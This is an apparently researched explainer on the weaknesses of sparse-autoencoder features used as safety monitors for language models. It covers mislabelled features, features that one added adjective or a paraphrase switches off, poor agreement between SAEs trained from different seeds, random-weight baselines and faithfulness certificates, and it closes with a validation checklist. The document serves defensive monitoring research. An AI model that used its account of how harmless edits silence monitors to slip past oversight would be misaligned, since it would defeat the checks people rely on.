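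A feature is likely to miss texts that fit its label more often than texts that resemble its known activating examples, because labels are often too broad. When Tian and colleagues added a feature's automatic description to the prompt for generating test texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels. One feature was labelled as instructions for web development, but texts written to match the label produced zero activation, and the feature actually responded to the programming language Dart. Another was labelled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The examples were selected to show the advantage of the paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

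The strength of an inactive feature as evidence that a request is safe depends on the feature's miss rate. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and a feature never raises a false alarm. If the feature detects 90% of dangerous requests, a request on which it stays inactive has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If it detects only half, the chance falls only from 1% to 0.5%.

### One adjective can switch features off

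Small edits to a text can change many of its active features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, call this set-level instability. They put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", then added up to five compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun alone became inactive on the same noun when adjectives preceded it. The share grew with each adjective, and often with depth in the model. If features worked like independent tags, adding a colour would add colour features and leave the others active.

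In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had already been active at an earlier layer when the researchers applied the same SAE there. Of these, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, not a strongly negative one. A monitor that uses pre-activations would get a smaller value for these features, while one that uses final activations would get zero. This may help explain why pre-activations worked better for RAGLens on small models.

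Bolik and colleagues found that in wide SAEs trained on artificial data, the features for two concepts together were, as hoped, close to the union of the features for each. Texts that share many active features also formed sensible groups, such as reports of political meetings. So the lists of active features do carry meaning, but they depend heavily on context. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce it, showed similar trends. There is no obvious standard for what share of features switched off is too high, so it would help to know the share for an edit that does change the meaning, such as "toy shovel".

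A monitor that needs several features to be active at once is the most vulnerable to harmless edits that switch features off. If an edit switches off each of three features independently with a probability of 30%, all three stay active 34% of the time, and at least one does 97% of the time. Real losses are probably correlated, but a monitor whose score can be raised by any one feature should still be safer.

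Top-K SAEs have a further problem because adding one feature to the active set always removes another. If the limit is three and four features have strengths of 5, 3, 1.01 and 1.00, a tiny change in wording can swap the last two. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies features that become inactive under paraphrase for this reason. It uses the share of tokens with a margin below 0.01 at the cutoff as a warning sign.

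### A second SAE learns different features

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), two SAEs that differed only in their seeds shared 30% of their features. Each had 131,072 features and was trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42%. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns both gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other SAE. Many of these had labels that predicted their activity well, so a good label does not show that another training run would find the feature.

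Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Agreement between two of these SAEs may therefore overstate how reliably a feature would reappear in an SAE trained from a different seed.

The largest study of this problem is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds at layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained one with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features:

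| SAE type | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Top-K | 32 | 62% | 5% | 86% |
| Top-K | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 88% |

The JumpReLU figures are the most relevant to Gemma Scope, though Gemma Scope's SAEs are trained on larger models and often have many more features. The earlier evidence that a very low L0 mixes concepts is a reason to raise L0, but a higher L0 made top-K features less stable. JumpReLU features lost little stability as L0 rose. More training improved stability only up to a point, and in the main top-K setting about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

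Gerasimov and colleagues defend SAEs on two grounds. First, removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often and respond more to fragments of words. Second, the unstable features lie in roughly the same region of the hidden state in every run, even though the individual features differ. In a test on artificial data, 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions reappeared almost every time, while 20 that shared a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable gave an SAE that reconstructed the hidden state nearly as well as a standard one.

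*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that SAEs can achieve high feature consistency and that researchers should measure it. It proposes matching the features of two SAEs and averaging the similarity of the matched pairs. A score of 1 means that the two SAEs have essentially the same features.

### Replacing the SAE behind a monitor

Feature numbers don't carry over between SAEs, so a monitor's list of features is useless with a new SAE. Matching features by direction helps only partly, because some have no counterpart in the new SAE. If each feature independently has a 75% chance of reappearing, which is roughly the average on GPT-2, a monitor with three features keeps all of them 42% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it keeps all three 3% of the time. Even a feature counted as shared may point up to 46 degrees away from its counterpart,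 and it has its own bias and threshold, so the monitor's old flag threshold no longer applies.

A company that changes its SAE should therefore select the features, train the classifier and set the threshold again. Past alarms and their explanations may not be comparable with later ones. A monitor that combines many features from the same region should lose less accuracy after the change than one that relies on a single named feature, but nobody seems to have tested this on a risk monitor.

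A company can often keep using a JumpReLU monitor after a better SAE comes out, because the monitor needs only a few encoder rows, biases and thresholds from the old one. If the company replaces the language model, the features need retraining because the old rows were not trained on the new model's hidden states. A dense probe also needs retraining in that case, but logistic regression with a standard penalty has a single best solution, so the random seed makes no difference.

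### Features from an untrained model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores, so good scores alone don't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The scores are probably similar because a random network still passes on information about its input words, so a feature can respond to one word and get an accurate label.

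Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels could still score well for interpretability. A high interpretability score for an "uncertainty" label is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned.

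Good classification is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained classifiers on the five best features of each SAE, and SAEs with partly random components scored only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones. A monitor can work well on random directions because, among thousands of them, a few will roughly align with the concept being monitored.

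In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) provide some of the best evidence in favour of features, using the model's weights instead of texts that activate each feature. They multiplied each feature's decoder column by the matrix that produces the logits to see which tokens the feature should promote. In Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Liu and Deng then suppressed 100 of these features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. This changed the predicted logit more than suppressing a matched feature without a coherent group in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features.

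These features do what their weights predict, at least on the prompts that activate them most. But the evidence covers only features that promote particular words. A feature for doubt or for a dangerous plan might not promote any particular word, so it may well be among the other three quarters of features.

### What the reconstruction error contains

An SAE can lose a large part of a signal even when its reconstruction error is small. In the worked example, the hidden state was (1, 2) and the reconstruction was (0.36, 1.98). The squared error is 8% of the hidden state's squared length, yet the reconstruction has lost 64% of the first coordinate. If that coordinate indicated wrong answers, the monitor would perform badly even though the SAE looked accurate.

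*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that a linear map can predict much of an SAE's reconstruction error from the hidden state. It proposes that the error consists largely of linear features the SAE has not yet learned, and that a wider SAE leaves fewer of them. Some of these missing features could be the ones a risk monitor needs.

The gap may be larger in specialised fields. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), the reconstruction errors of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text were more linearly predictable than those of SAEs trained only on clinical text. A hospital that used a general SAE to detect doubtful medical answers might therefore lose signals that a specialised one would keep. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a related gap for images. A linear classifier on the original representation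 reached an F1 of 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of top-K features and 0.752 for the best combination of ReLU features, although the methods used different amounts of supervision.

None of these studies measured how much information about wrong answers or risk the SAE's reconstruction error contains. The closest evidence is the harmful-intent comparison, where a probe on the reconstruction performed much worse under distribution shift than a probe on the hidden state. Training a probe on the reconstruction error alone would test this directly for any monitor. If that probe predicts mistakes well, the SAE has left out information that the monitor needs.

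### What a faithfulness certificate covers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether an SAE keeps enough of the hidden state to preserve the model's predictions, and answer with a mathematical guarantee. They replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and use the result to put an upper limit on the original model's average next-token loss. The limit is the sum of four terms. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences, they are, in bits:

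| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss when the model runs on the reconstruction | 6.206 |
| Average difference from the original model's loss | 0.915 |
| Allowance for texts that need a feature absent from the calibration text | 0.049 |
| Allowance for the limited size of the test sample | 0.748 |
| Limit on the original model's loss | 7.918 |

The guarantee holds with 95% confidence if the test sequences are independent draws from the text source of interest and the researchers fix the model, the SAE and the feature pool beforehand. They also average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, because this kind of bound requires a loss that cannot become infinite.

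The model's measured loss was about 5.3 bits and a uniform guess scores 16.97, so the certificate is informative but loose. Bounding the model's loss directly, without the SAE, gives 5.5 bits. The certificate is useful only as a test of the SAE. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also obtained limits below a uniform guess. For Llama, the layer made a large difference:

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss on the reconstruction | Top guess unchanged | Best possible limit |
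|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 bits | 1% | 26.3 bits |
| 16 | 10.7 bits | 18% | 17.0 bits |
| 24 | 7.9 bits | 47% | 10.7 bits |
| 30 | 6.2 bits | 67% | 7.2 bits |

The last column assumes unlimited test data, so more data would not bring the limit for layers 4 or 16 below a uniform guess. Even at layer 30, the model's top guess changed on a third of the tokens. The low figures partly reflect the top-64 rule that the researchers applied to every SAE. Results for GPT-2 Small differed little between layers.

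A monitor at layer 4 or 16 may still work when the certificate fails, because the failure there comes partly from later layers amplifying the reconstruction error, which doesn't affect a monitor. A good certificate isn't enough to show that a monitor works, because it is based on average loss on general web text. If one text in a thousand were risky and the reconstruction ruined the model's predictions on all the risky texts, the average loss would rise by at most 0.017 bits.

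Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested whether the learned features matter by reassigning every activation to a different feature according to one fixed random scheme. The loss gap rose substantially in all three models, so the reconstruction depends on which features are active, not only on how many. They say explicitly that they are not certifying what individual features mean, and they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might pass the same test.

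### Checks before relying on a feature

- Insert the feature's strongest words into unrelated text, with random words as a control, and rewrite matching text without them. None of the 40 Gemma-2-9B "reasoning" features survived such rewriting.
- Compare the feature with the length of the hidden state, which tracked some of Lee's features with a correlation of up to 0.91.
- Confirm the feature on prompts that played no part in choosing it, since one of Lee's paradox features rests on three prompts.
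- Write new cases that match the label and count the misses. Among well-labelled features in the study by Tian and colleagues, 6% missed at least half.
- Make harmless edits and see whether the monitor's score holds, because a single adjective can switch off a fifth or more of a noun's features.
- Look for the feature in an SAE with another seed where one exists, and rebuild the monitor whenever its SAE changes. Two SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.
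- Train the same monitor on an SAE with random directions, which came within 3% to 8% of trained SAEs in classification.
- Train a probe on the reconstruction error, which contains linear structure that the SAE has not learned.
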